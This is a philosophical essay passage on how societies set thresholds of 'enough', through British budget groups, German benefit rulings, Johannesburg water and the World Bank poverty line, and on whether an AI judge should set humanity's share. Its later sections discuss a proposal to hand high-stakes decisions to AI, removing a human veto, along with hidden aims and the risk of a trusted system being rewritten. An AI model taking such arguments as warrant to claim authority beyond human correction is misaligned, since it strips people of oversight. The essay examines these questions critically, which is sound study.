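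The philosopher Fabienne Peter calls a closely related problem the political egalitarian's dilemma. If democrats demand a lot of equality among participants, they settle many questions of justice before anyone has deliberated. If they demand little, some people will have a much better chance than others of influencing the result.

One reply is that the minimum people need to take part is much smaller than a full account of enough. But participants need food, health, safety, schooling, free speech and time, which already cover much of Nussbaum's list, so accepting this minimum settles a good deal about which capabilities matter. It settles much less about the level, particularly for humanity. Humanity now uses roughly 2,500 watts of power per person. Suppose, generously, that everyone needs this much to take part in a fair decision. The smallest share per person that Bostrom and Shulman propose,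 a quadrillionth of the Sun's output, is about 3.8 × 10¹¹ watts, or some 150 million times as much. Power is only a crude stand-in for opportunity, but a minimum for taking part would leave almost the whole range of proposed shares open.

Another reply is that legitimacy comes in degrees. Crocker holds that a society can be more or less democratic, depending on how many people take part, how deeply they deliberate, how many questions they decide and how much control they have. In the early United States only white men with land could vote, but narrower electorates made some of the decisions that later widened the vote. People can begin with an imperfect vote and use it to improve the next one. This stops the regress, but it helps little if the early decision is hard to reverse, as it would be if humanity accepted a share of resources that it could never renegotiate.

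Claassen's argument also leaves democrats free to deny that philosophers should set the threshold. They must admit that some philosophy comes before the vote. But a theorist can specify what a fair vote requires without gaining any right to choose its outcome, just as someone can know that jurors must be awake and must not take bribes without having decided the case.

Nussbaum faces a similar problem, because her list of ten capabilities includes effective participation in the political choices that govern one's life. If a philosopher or a machine secured the other nine at generous levels, people with no say in those choices would still be below the threshold for the tenth. So on her account, nobody can give people enough by deciding everything for them.

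### When the expert is a machine

Much of this would still apply if the expert were an AI judge. Human voters could still ask for too little, and somebody would still have to say what a fair vote requires. An AI judge might help with both by describing futures that people had not imagined, or by identifying which groups lacked the information or time to take part. Like a human selector, it could follow Robeyns's criteria by stating its list, explaining its method and publishing its ideal threshold before the feasible one.

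Claassen's defence of the philosopher is harder to extend to an AI system that reasons far better than any human. It works because the philosopher is one citizen among others, who can argue against her list and win. Crocker, for example, can go through Nussbaum's reasoning and point out where dignity fails to support an item. The AI system would have no equals among the public, so people might be unable to find the weak step in its case. They also might not know whether they had accepted its list because it was right or because they could not answer it.

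Human theorists also live the kind of life they judge. When Nussbaum asks whether a life without play or friendship is worthy of a human being, she can draw on her own experience of both. An AI judge would have to infer the answer from what humans say and do. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because Nussbaum also had to learn from others. She never carried bricks for a living, and she changed her list because Indian women told her what it had underrated. An AI could listen to far more people than she could.

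But Nussbaum knew something of the fear of violence or humiliation from her own life, which helped her understand what the women meant. A machine might record the same words and give them the wrong weight. Nussbaum is also human, so if she and other theorists persuaded every country to set the minimum too low, they and their families would have to live with it, unlike an AI judge that made the same mistake.

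## How have societies decided what counts as enough?

The officials who set minimums seldom have to live on them, and societies have dealt with this in different ways. In Britain, members of the public draw up a minimum budget. German judges let parliament set the amount of a basic benefit but required it to show how it had worked the amount out. South African judges disagreed about how much water is sufficient, and the highest court then declined to set an amount. The World Bank derives its poverty line from the lines that poor countries set for themselves.

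### Britain's item-by-item budget

Since 2008, researchers at Loughborough University have asked groups of people what a household needs for an acceptable standard of living in the United Kingdom. Their answers make up the Minimum Income Standard. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) sets out the latest figures and the method.

A group usually has six to eight members from varied backgrounds, all from the kind of household they are discussing, so pensioners decide what pensioners need and parents decide what families need. Participants consider the needs of an imagined person rather than their own. They picture themselves walking around that person's home and list what it should contain, including the quality of each item, where to buy it and how long it should last. The definition they use covers food, clothes and shelter, but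 also "the opportunities and choices necessary to participate in society".

Experts then check parts of the list. A nutritionist turns the group's meals into a week's menu and suggests changes to make it healthier, and energy specialists calculate how much fuel the home would use. Later groups consider the nutritionist's suggestions and can settle points on which an earlier group was split. Finally, the researchers price everything in the shops. *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2024* (Davis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2024) contains the last budgets that groups drew up from scratch. In 2026, 13 new groups reviewed those budgets and could change an item only if they gave a clear reason and reached consensus.

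The groups discuss individual items. When a man in Bristol suggested that hair braiding was a luxury, a mother replied that her mixed-heritage children needed it, and the groups kept it in the budget. Groups of working-age adults added a streaming service at £5.99 a month. Some participants said they could manage without one, but others argued that people who had not seen popular programmes felt left out of conversations.

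A single working-age adult now needs £483.32 a week, including £136.93 for rent, and would have to earn £31,500 a year to afford it. A couple with two children would have to earn £77,400 between them. After housing costs, out-of-work benefits provide 24% of the income that working-age adults without children need, 28% for couples with children and 36% for lone parents. A single adult working full-time on the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for workers aged 21 and over, reaches 73%, and single pensioners reach 90%.

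The government can ignore these figures. The Big Issue's *Universal credit is set to rise*, an opinion piece about Britain's main working-age benefit, complains that the basic rate, £98 a week for a single person over 25 from April 2026, is not based on any assessment of what people need. It also cites a Joseph Rowntree Foundation estimate that the rate is about £1,000 a year too low. Measured against the Minimum Income Standard, the shortfall would be about ten times as large, so the foundation must have used a much barer standard of enough for that estimate.

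One objection to the British procedure is that participants don't have to pay for what they put on the list, so they never have to choose, as a government might, between a week's holiday for every family and shorter hospital waiting lists. Another is that few people take part, roughly a hundred in the 2026 review. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation answers part of this by limiting what it claims for the figure. It says that the standard covers needs, not wants, and that it is not a poverty line, because the researchers never asked the groups to define poverty. Nearly all households that are officially in poverty fall below the standard, but so do many others.

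The 2026 review also shows how circumstances affect what people ask for. Earlier groups had assumed that pensioners and families could rent a home from a council or housing association. The new groups still thought these homes were good enough, but no longer believed that people could get one within a reasonable time. A father in Cardiff with a disabled son had been told to expect to wait at least eight years. The groups based their budgets on private renting instead, which they considered less secure. It also costs more, so a single pensioner renting privately now needs about £5,000 a year more than one in social housing.

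Adaptive preferences usually lead people to ask for less. Here, people settled for a less secure home but needed more money. A resource holder who looked only at the income figure might conclude that pensioners had become more demanding.

### Germany's insistence on a method

In 2005, Germany merged two benefits for people out of work into one, widely known as Hartz IV. A single adult in the western states received €345 a month, with rent and heating paid separately. Partners who lived together received €311 each, and a child under 14 received €207. Families sued, arguing that this was too little, and two lower courts asked the country's constitutional court whether the law was valid.

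The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010) held that the constitution's protection of human dignity and its commitment to a welfare state together give everyone in need a right to the means of physical existence and to a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. The constitution does not set a figure. What people need for a dignified life depends on a society's views and its stage of development, so the elected parliament must decide this and put the result into law. Parliament has more latitude over what people need to take part in social life than over what they need to survive. This is close to the idea of a factual floor above which someone has to choose.

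The judges therefore asked only whether the amount was evidently insufficient. They decided that it was not, partly because a welfare association's study had concluded that the allowance could pay for a full diet. They examined the calculation more closely, asking whether parliament had understood its goal, chosen a suitable method and gathered the necessary facts, and whether it could justify every step of the arithmetic. If parliament did not disclose its calculations, the benefit would be unconstitutional for that reason alone.

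Parliament's method started from the Federal Statistical Office's five-yearly survey of the income and spending of about 60,000 households. Officials took the poorest fifth of single-person households and left out those who lived mainly on welfare payments. People on benefits can spend only what they receive, so including them would have let the old benefit help determine the new one. The officials then added up what the remaining households spent and removed whatever was unnecessary or paid for elsewhere. The judges accepted this method and said that pricing a basket of goods, as the British groups do, would also have been acceptable.

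They objected that officials had not followed their own method. The officials had reduced the clothing allowance to exclude furs and the leisure allowance to exclude gliders and sports boats, without knowing whether poor households bought any of these things. They had removed 15% of spending on electricity and 80% of spending on spare parts for vehicles without data to support either percentage. They had left out all education spending without giving a reason. Between surveys, they had raised the benefit in line with pensions, which follow wages and the finances of the pension system, not the cost of food or clothes.

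The children's rate was worse, because officials had set it at 60% of a single adult's and nobody had investigated what children needed. The judges wrote that "children are not small adults" and that a child who can't afford school books, exercise books or a calculator may not succeed at school.

The judges gave parliament until the end of 2010 to set the benefit again by a proper procedure. They let the existing payments continue until then, because striking them down would have left people with no legal claim to any benefit. People with unusual and recurring needs could claim extra support at once. But the judges did not require parliament to pay more, and said they had no power to set an amount themselves.

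In a case note on the ruling, the legal scholar Stefanie Egidy argues that the benefits were unconstitutional mainly because of the lack of statistical investigation behind them. Some economists thought the judges had avoided the larger questions. In the ifo Institute's *New rules for Hartz IV*, Joachim Möller of the Institute for Employment Research called the ruling prudent and balanced, but considered the issues the judges had left aside much more central than those they had decided.

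Critics also think the recalculated amounts are too low. A single adult's allowance in 2026 is €563 a month, unchanged since 2024, according to the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the German states. Der Paritätische (2023), a federation of welfare organisations, used the 2018 household survey and the legal formula for increases to calculate an allowance of €813 for 2024, which is €250, or 44%, more. The two sides still disagreed on the amount, but because the method was transparent, the federation could calculate an alternative and publish it beside the official one.

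The spending of poor households may also show what they can afford rather than what is enough. A paper in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, cites nutritional research suggesting that the poorest 15% to 20% of people are too poor to eat healthily. The British method avoids this problem, at least for food, because a nutritionist checks the menu against healthy eating guidelines. The German data are also old, since the amounts for 2026 still rest on the 2018 survey. The next full recalculation must wait for the results of the 2023 survey, according to the explanatory notes to the draft *Regelbedarfsstufen-Fortschreibungsverordnung 2026* (2025), the regulation that updates the amounts.

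### South Africa's litres of water

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to sufficient water and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve this right progressively. In 2001, the minister responsible for water set a minimum of 25 litres per person per day or 6,000 litres per household per month. Johannesburg adopted a policy of giving every account holder the first 6,000 litres free.

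Five residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, went to court, arguing that the city's free water allowance was not enough. They also objected to the prepaid meters, which shut off the water when a household had used its allowance and kept it off until someone bought credit.

The monthly allowance comes to about 200 litres a day, or 25 litres each for eight people. An average Johannesburg household had 3.2 members, who could use about 60 litres each. But the city gave the allowance to each plot, however many people lived there, and poor residents often let out rooms or shacks in their yards. An average plot in Phiri held 8.8 people. The first applicant, Lindiwe Mazibuko, lived on a plot with 20 people, who would have had 10 litres each.

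In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*, South Africa's High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres of water per person per day. The Supreme Court of Appeal put the amount needed for dignified human existence at 42 litres. In 2009, the Constitutional Court overturned both decisions and refused to adopt any figure.

| Who set the amount | Litres per person per day | Largest household that 6,000 litres a month would supply |
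|---|---|---|
| Minister in 2001, followed by the city | 25 | 8 people |
| High Court, 2008 | 50 | 4 people |
| Supreme Court of Appeal, 2009 | 42 | 4 people |
| Constitutional Court, 2009 | No figure | Not applicable |

Kate O'Regan, who wrote the Constitutional Court's judgment, gave two main reasons for not fixing an amount of water. First, the text of the constitution requires the state to take reasonable steps towards the right and does not let everyone demand sufficient water immediately. When South Africa adopted the constitution, millions of people lacked basic necessities, and no government could have supplied them all at once. Second, a fixed amount might prevent courts from taking account of circumstances. The amount people need depends on how the water reaches them and what they use it for, and the experts in the case gave many different answers.

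O'Regan's other reason was that judges were the wrong people to choose. Ministers and legislators are better able to study social conditions and budgets, and voters can remove them if their targets are too low. The judges would still intervene if a government did nothing, excluded people unreasonably or ignored those in the most desperate need.

Johannesburg's policy passed this test. The city showed that tracking how many people lived on each plot would be very hard, and that a larger allowance for every plot would mostly benefit small households. Heavy users paid higher rates, which helped pay for the free water. After the residents went to court, the city also added 4,000 litres a month for poor households that registered. By January 2007, only 118,000 households had registered, although at least 500,000 seemed to be eligible. Even with the extra water, the people on Mazibuko's plot would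 have had less than 17 litres each a day.

According to *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*, a summary by ESCR-Net, an international network of human rights groups, activists for social and economic rights were dismayed by the ruling. Before the case, the legal scholar David Bilchitz and others had urged the court to recognise a "minimum core" for each right, a basic level that the state must provide. A United Nations committee interprets the international treaty on these rights in a similar way. The strongest argument for a minimum core is that a policy can be reasonable overall and still leave some people with too little. Mazibuko's household had less than half the amount per person that the minister had set, but the city still met the national standard because it supplied 6,000 litres to the household.

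If a judge had fixed the amount at 50 litres, O'Regan could have asked why 50 was sufficient and 42 was not, as critics of sufficientarianism ask about every threshold. The disagreement between the two lower courts suggests that neither had a conclusive answer. The minister who chose 25 litres had no conclusive answer either, but served in a government that voters could remove. O'Regan also noted that the residents could have challenged the national regulation directly, but had dropped that part of their case.

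### The World Bank's poverty line

The World Bank counts the world's poorest people using an international poverty line, which its economists base on the poverty lines of poor countries. National statisticians in those countries usually work out the cost of a diet that supplies a fixed number of calories, often about 2,100 a day per person, and add an allowance for other goods.

The economists convert the national lines into a common currency using purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that adjust for differences in prices. They then choose a typical value, which was about $1 a day in 1990. In June 2025 the Bank raised the line from $2.15, in 2017 prices, to $3.00, in 2021 prices. Someone living on $3.00 a day can buy about as much as $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021.

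The new international poverty line is the median of the national lines in low-income countries. If there were only five such countries, with lines of $2.20, $2.60, $3.00, $3.40 and $5.00, the median would be $3.00, and it would stay there even if the last country raised its line to $10. No single government can raise the international line by setting a generous line of its own, but a general rise in poor countries' standards will raise it over time. This largely explains the 2025 change. American prices rose by only about a tenth between 2017 and 2021, but several poor countries had improved their surveys and adopted higher national lines.

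The revision, which also included new survey data, raised the Bank's estimate of extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million people, though the additional 125 million had not become poorer. The Bank also publishes higher lines, now $4.20 a day for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income ones.

Critics have long thought the international line is too low. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued in *The Parlous State of Poverty Eradication* (2020) that it was far below what a dignified life requires and made the world's progress against poverty look better than it was. In South Africa, for example, about 19% of people were poor by the Bank's line but about 55% by the national one. In *How Not to Count the Poor*, the economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge object to the method used to set the line.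 They argue that it has no clear connection to what people need to buy, and that statisticians in every country should calculate the cost of achieving the same basic capabilities, such as being adequately nourished.

Defenders of the $3.00 line reply that it measures extreme poverty by the standards of the poorest countries and was never meant to show when people have enough. A low common line also makes it possible to compare countries. These are fair reasons to use the line as a statistic, but they wouldn't justify using it as a sufficiency threshold. A resource holder could set such a threshold by observing what the poorest people count as the minimum and offering everyone the same.

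### Voice, expertise and challenge

The procedures differ in whether the people who must live at the threshold have a say, what experts do, and whether anyone can challenge the result.

| Procedure | Voice of those at the threshold | Role of experts | Ways to challenge the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British budget groups | Direct, though groups include better-off people too | Advise on food and fuel; researchers run the process | New groups can change it, but it has no legal force |
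| German basic benefit | Through votes, lawsuits and survey data | Calculate for a parliament that decides | Courts can review the method and, more lightly, the amount |
| Johannesburg's free water | Through votes and lawsuits | Advise officials and give evidence | Courts can ask whether the policy is reasonable |
| World Bank poverty line | None that is direct | Decide | Public criticism and pressure from member governments |

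Giving the public a direct voice seems to go with a higher threshold. The British budget for a single adult, excluding rent, council tax, water and fuel, is about £285 a week. At any recent exchange rate, that is more than twice the German allowance, which also excludes rent and heating. The comparison is rough, because the German allowance covers household electricity and prices differ between the countries. It also doesn't show that participation caused the difference, because the German parliament has to fund whatever it decides, while nobody has to pay for the standard the British groups set. If the British groups knew that their figure would become law and raise their taxes, they might choose a lower one.

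People can also have less say than they appear to. Residents of Phiri could choose between a prepaid meter and a yard tap that supplied no more than 6,000 litres a month. Those who refused both received seven days' notice before the city cut off their water. Mazibuko, who said that nobody had offered her the tap, refused a meter and had no supply from the end of March until October 2004. The city could later cite a satisfaction score of 8.11 out of 10 from a survey in the area, but residents gained influence over the size of the free allowance only by going to court.

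Experts had the most influence where their assumptions were hardest to see. A British pensioner can look at the budget and object that £20 is too little for a takeaway. The German figure of €345 reflected a deduction for gliders, but few people could tell that from the figure alone. The deduction came to light because judges could make officials explain it. A poor person in Malawi has no comparable way to question how economists in Washington converted her country's prices, though other economists can and do.

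The right to challenge a figure was valuable even when the challengers lost. Johannesburg's residents did not win a larger allowance for everyone, but their case made the city's reasoning public, and during the case the city decided to give poor households more water. The German families won a new calculation but no guarantee of more money. Judges in both countries said that officials had to justify their choice, but declined to make it for them. They declined because they thought choosing the amount was a job for people whom voters could remove, not because they lacked intelligence or evidence.

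All four procedures operate among humans, under institutions that people can contest. A claimant who has never studied statistics can understand why a deduction for gliders needs evidence, and a lawyer can argue this before judges whom the government obeys. If a minister sets the water allowance too low, voters can choose another government. If an AI judge set the threshold, humans might have no court that could order a resource holder to recalculate. In that respect, they could be closer to the position of peoples whose needs a conquering power decided for them.

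## Would a superior AI judge the threshold more accurately?

A judge that nobody can overrule might still deserve to be believed if it is much more likely than anyone else to be right. An AI judge could know far more about human lives than any person or group setting the threshold. A British budget group speaks for one kind of household in one country, while an AI system could interview every adult on Earth in their own language, ask again each year, and compare the answers with records of health, spending and schooling. If two similar villages asked for very different amounts, it could find out why.

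An AI judge could also be more consistent. The lower courts in Lindiwe Mazibuko's case chose different amounts of water. If one system ruled on every claim, the amount would not depend on which judges heard the case.

Humans and digital minds both have a stake in where the threshold is set. An AI judge with no stake in it might also be impartial, weighing their claims as Roger Crisp's impartial spectator would. But it would resemble the digital claimants more than the human ones, so humans could not simply assume that it did not favour its own kind.

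### Handing over high-stakes decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and revise their values in response to argument. Adelstein was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The decisions he covers include how to use distant galaxies and how to treat digital minds, but he does not discuss who should say what is enough for humans.

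His main reasons are virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution had no moral aims, whereas designers can aim for compassion and honesty, so AI systems could surpass people in both. Greater intelligence would help with decisions that depend on difficult facts. Speed would matter if technology changed faster than humans could deliberate. It matters less for a sufficiency threshold, because a resource holder could hand over a provisional share while people deliberated.

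Bentham's Bulldog adds that humans have a poor moral record. Nearly every past society practised oppressive discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and he would find it suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. He also doubts that people would follow good moral advice if they merely consulted AI systems, since people rarely act on unwelcome conclusions. He therefore rejects a human veto in the long run, which he compares to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

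Chess makes this comparison look stronger than it is, because everyone can see from Carlsen's wins that he has better judgement. A judge of how much is enough for humanity would have no such results.

Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, that they are good at philosophy, and that their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons. He also wants them to succeed first at less important decisions, such as running a company. He thinks current systems are not coherent enough. If the handover came early, he would ideally want a legal process for humans to take back control.

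He also suggests a compromise in which humans control the solar system and "a big slice of resources" while AI systems direct the rest. Humans would then depend less on the judge, because they would run their own share as they liked. Somebody would still have to decide how large that share should be. The solar system alone is a tiny part of the galaxy, which has at least a hundred billion stars.

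One commenter on Forethought's site objected that whoever controls an AI system can rewrite it, so a company or state could build a virtuous system, win people's trust and then take it over. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he supports a handover only to systems that really are virtuous. The commenter answered that virtue does not protect a system from someone who can rewrite it. That answer is convincing, since a system could pass a test of its judgement and then be altered before it rules on the threshold.

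Another reader doubted that AI systems could know what people value, because the data do not exist. He wrote that people keep telling him why he voted for Brexit, and they are always wrong. Someone suggested a worldwide census of values. A census would help with present values, but it could not record what people would think of a life that nobody has lived yet.

A third commenter asked how a system that has no body and does not face extinction could have any feeling for the stakes. Another reply called human intuitions about stakes unreliable and often biased. Someone who has known hunger may overrate it relative to a deprivation she has never experienced.

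Some readers also complained that the essay assumes there are moral truths to find. Bentham's Bulldog denies that it does. If there are none, he wants AI systems to find a compromise between the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection, as if each theory had seats in a parliament. But the AI would need a rule for reaching that compromise. Suppose that after reflection 40% of people favoured a threshold of 1,000 times the sunlight Earth now receives, 35% favoured 10,000 times and 25% favoured a million times. The most popular figure would be 1,000, the median 10,000 and the average about 254,000. An AI judge could calculate all three, but it could not determine which to use by intelligence alone.

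### When it is rational to defer

Whether to believe an AI judge is a separate question from whether it may impose its figure. In philosophy, epistemic deference means giving special weight to a better judge's view. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when AI systems deserve it. He counts something as an epistemic authority for a person if it is much better placed than that person to find the truth in some field, and the person recognises this and can use its help.

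The strongest form of deference is preemption, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities. A person who treats a doctor's diagnosis as preemptive lets it replace her own reasons instead of adding it to them.

The track-record argument favors the AI's judgement. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, with the system right on 27% of all questions and the person right on 7%. If the person always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows it in only half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 80% of the time. Mixing in her own judgement makes her less accurate unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about.

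Lange raises three objections to preemption and thinks that AI makes each of them worse:

- Authorities can overlook reasons that a layperson has. A system with an impressive record may seem to have considered everything, so users may stop mentioning what they know.
- Preemption can trap people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. AI systems can shape what people see, and they show few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that expose a bad human expert.
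- Someone who drops her own reasons needs others to put in their place. An opaque system may supply only an answer, which leaves her with a belief and no understanding of it.

He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which people treat the system's answer as a weighty reason to add to their own. They should still defer by default to a system that has earned authority. They should withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, when the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. These are ways of recognising the 7% in the track-record argument.

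Setting a sufficiency threshold soon takes an AI system outside the domains where it can be tested. Engineers could validate a system on nutrition, climate and energy use, so people would have good reason to accept its estimate of how much sunlight the biosphere needs. But nobody has tested any system on how much a species should have beside much more capable minds, and even a perfect record on the biosphere would not test that.

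Signs of unreliability are easier to look for. People could put the same case to the AI judge repeatedly, sometimes as a plea from humans and sometimes as a budget problem for the resource holder. If the amount it judged to be enough fell whenever the resource holder asked, that would show a bias. People could also check whether the judge gave economic growth the same importance as its developers did.

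Authorities on the threshold would often disagree. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading AI systems to agree before giving them power. If systems from rival companies agreed on a threshold, that would be some evidence for it, though weaker than it seemed if they had learned from the same texts. If they disagreed, that would be a reason not to defer to any of them. Human theorists such as Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen also disagree, but it is hard to say whether they are as reliable as the AI systems when nobody can score the accuracy of either.

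Ordinary people would have the most to contribute when they know of evidence the AI has not considered. A community may know why it values a practice without having written the reason down. Lange suggests that users put such reasons to the system and ask for a new assessment, or weigh the reasons themselves. As an AI judge improved, people would less often find something it had missed, and they might more easily assume there was nothing to find.

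On Lange's view, then, humans should mostly defer to a well-tested AI judge about the floor, but above it they should treat the AI's figure as one reason among several. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities in any field, though some medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. He does not say how much weight to give a system that falls short, which anyone setting a threshold would need to know.

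### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Lange's examples concern matters of fact, and many philosophers doubt that people should defer to others about morality in the same way. It is normal to take a chemist's word that a well is safe, but someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trusted friend told her so seems to lack something, even if the friend is right. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that she lacks moral understanding, the grasp of why an act is wrong that would let her judge new cases for herself. The philosopher David Enoch defends moral deference, arguing that a person who insists on her own opinion when someone else is more likely to judge correctly exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged.

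Enoch's argument applies well to a threshold, because billions of people would live with the result, and that matters much more than the personal growth of whoever sets it. But not understanding the reasons for a threshold causes practical problems. Suppose an AI judge announced that 10,000 times Earth's present sunlight was enough, and people accepted the figure without understanding why. If the population then doubled, they would not know whether the figure should double too.

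Moral testimony also raises the problem of recognising an expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early attempt to build one, a program called MedEthEx. A professional medical ethicist considered a series of cases, such as a patient's refusal of treatment. She scored each possible response on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and chose the response she thought right. The program looked for a rule that explained all her choices and applied it to new cases. The paper points out that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated one ethicist's opinions. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks, and copying one ethicist's judgments does not establish that she is right.

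Current systems learn from far more people, but their developers still choose which answers to reward. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that hopes for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that engineers can build it into machines. Some philosophers defend both assumptions, but neither is generally accepted.

### Consistent and wrong

A simple model separates what consistency adds to accuracy from what it leaves untouched. Suppose that a correct threshold exists, and measure errors in orders of magnitude, so that an error of 1 means a figure ten times too high or ten times too low. Write *θ* for the correct answer and *X* for a judge's verdict, both on this scale. The judge's mean squared error has two parts:

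E[(*X* − *θ*)²] = Var(*X*) + (E[*X*] − *θ*)²

The variance measures how widely the judge's verdicts scatter around their average. The bias, E[*X*] − *θ*, is the difference between that average and the correct answer. There is no third term because the deviations above and below the average cancel out.

Suppose, for illustration, that individual people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and a shared bias of 0.3. For example, people might all put the threshold at half its correct value because they find great abundance hard to imagine. If 25 people judge independently and average their answers, the variance falls to 1/25, or 0.04. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias, which adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a mean squared error of 0.13.

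An AI judge with a spread of only 0.05 has a variance of 0.0025. It beats the panel only if its squared bias is below 0.13 − 0.0025 = 0.1275, so its bias must be under about 0.36, or a factor of 2.3.

| Judge | Spread | Bias | Mean squared error | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 11 |
| Average of 25 people | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| AI judge with a small bias | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 1.3 |
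| AI judge with a larger bias | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2525 | 3.2 |

An AI judge could therefore be twenty times as consistent as a person and still do worse than 25 people if its average answer were wrong by a factor of three. Asking it a thousand times would not help, because every answer would share the same bias. Enlarging the human panel would not help much either, because even a million people would have an error of about 0.09, nearly all of it from their shared bias. If the panelists all consulted the same AI assistant first, their errors would no longer be independent, and the panel would lose part of its advantage.

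The model changes if several figures are equally defensible. Suppose that any figure within 0.5 of a central value is acceptable, and that bias is measured from that value. The panel, with its bias of 0.3, would give an acceptable figure about 84% of the time. Because an AI judge is very consistent, it would almost always give an acceptable figure with a bias of 0.36 (more than 99% of the time) and almost never with a bias of 0.6 (about 2%).

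Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but measuring its bias requires an independent way to find the correct answer. Doctors can check an AI system's reading of a scan against a biopsy. No comparable test exists for how much is enough for humanity, and if one did, we would not need an AI to judge it.

Comparing the AI judge with a human panel doesn't solve this, because the panel's bias is unknown too. Suppose the AI judge's average answer is 0.5 lower than the panel's on a base-10 log scale. If the panel's answer is 0.3 too high, the AI judge's is 0.2 too low, and the AI is the better judge. If the panel's answer is 0.3 too low, the AI judge's is 0.8 too low, which is an error of more than a factor of six. The comparison would show the same 0.5 gap in both cases.

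Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally cannot be verified. He puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI systems would likely come closer than humans even if they failed. One of his proposals is for philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, then for the best systems to grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

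He finds a plan by Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust the ones that did best on moral questions too.

Shulman's plan would expose bad habits of reasoning but might not expose bad values, since a system that thought human settlement beyond Earth worthless could forecast elections as well as one that thought it essential. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection might only make a system's views coherent, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. He hopes to find the truth where very different systems converge. Convergence is good evidence to the extent that the systems' starting points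 are independent, and systems that learned from the same human writing would share some of them.

### How steady AI moral judgements are

Researchers have tested AI moral judgements for consistency and for some biases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in 11 ways that kept the conflict the same, and collected 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten versions from four models.

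Small changes, such as a different location, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. In a smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the same instructions to another part of the prompt, and the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Different models agreed on about 71% of dilemmas.

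The verdicts were least stable when the models had originally blamed nobody. More than half of those changed after a rewrite, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person. A dispute over humanity's share might well have nobody to blame, and each side would describe it from its own point of view. However, judging blame on Reddit is very different from estimating a threshold, and all four models date from 2024 or 2025.

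Newer models may be more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended reasoning. Each gave the same verdict on 90% to 100% of paraphrased scenarios. With only 10 pairs of scenarios, though, the true rates could be about 20 percentage points away. Changing the demographic details of the people in 10 other scenarios changed GPT-5.5's verdict in two of them without extended reasoning and in one with it.

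A Google DeepMind experiment most closely matches the model of spread and bias. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, extracted 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature and trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about them. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. These choices supplied the reward for its training. The researchers hoped that practice in arguing well would improve its moral judgement.

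The training made the model more consistent. Swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its other faults remained or grew. On everyday advice posts, it sided with whichever party was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. Its accuracy in choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. The training had reduced the spread of its judgments but not their bias. The test used a small model, and a much larger one might respond differently. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had fables with known morals and conflicts that they could present from both sides. People would have no known answer against which to check an AI judge's figure for humanity,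 although they could at least present the case from both sides.

### Errors that are hard to undo

Under squared error, a threshold ten times too low counts as no worse than one ten times too high, but low errors may be harder to reverse. Humans could later hand over part of a share that was too large. If the share were too small, the rest of the resources might already support new minds with claims of their own by the time anyone found the mistake, and taking the resources back could mean ending those minds' lives. People with too little would also have less power to demand a correction, and their children might grow up thinking the small share was normal.

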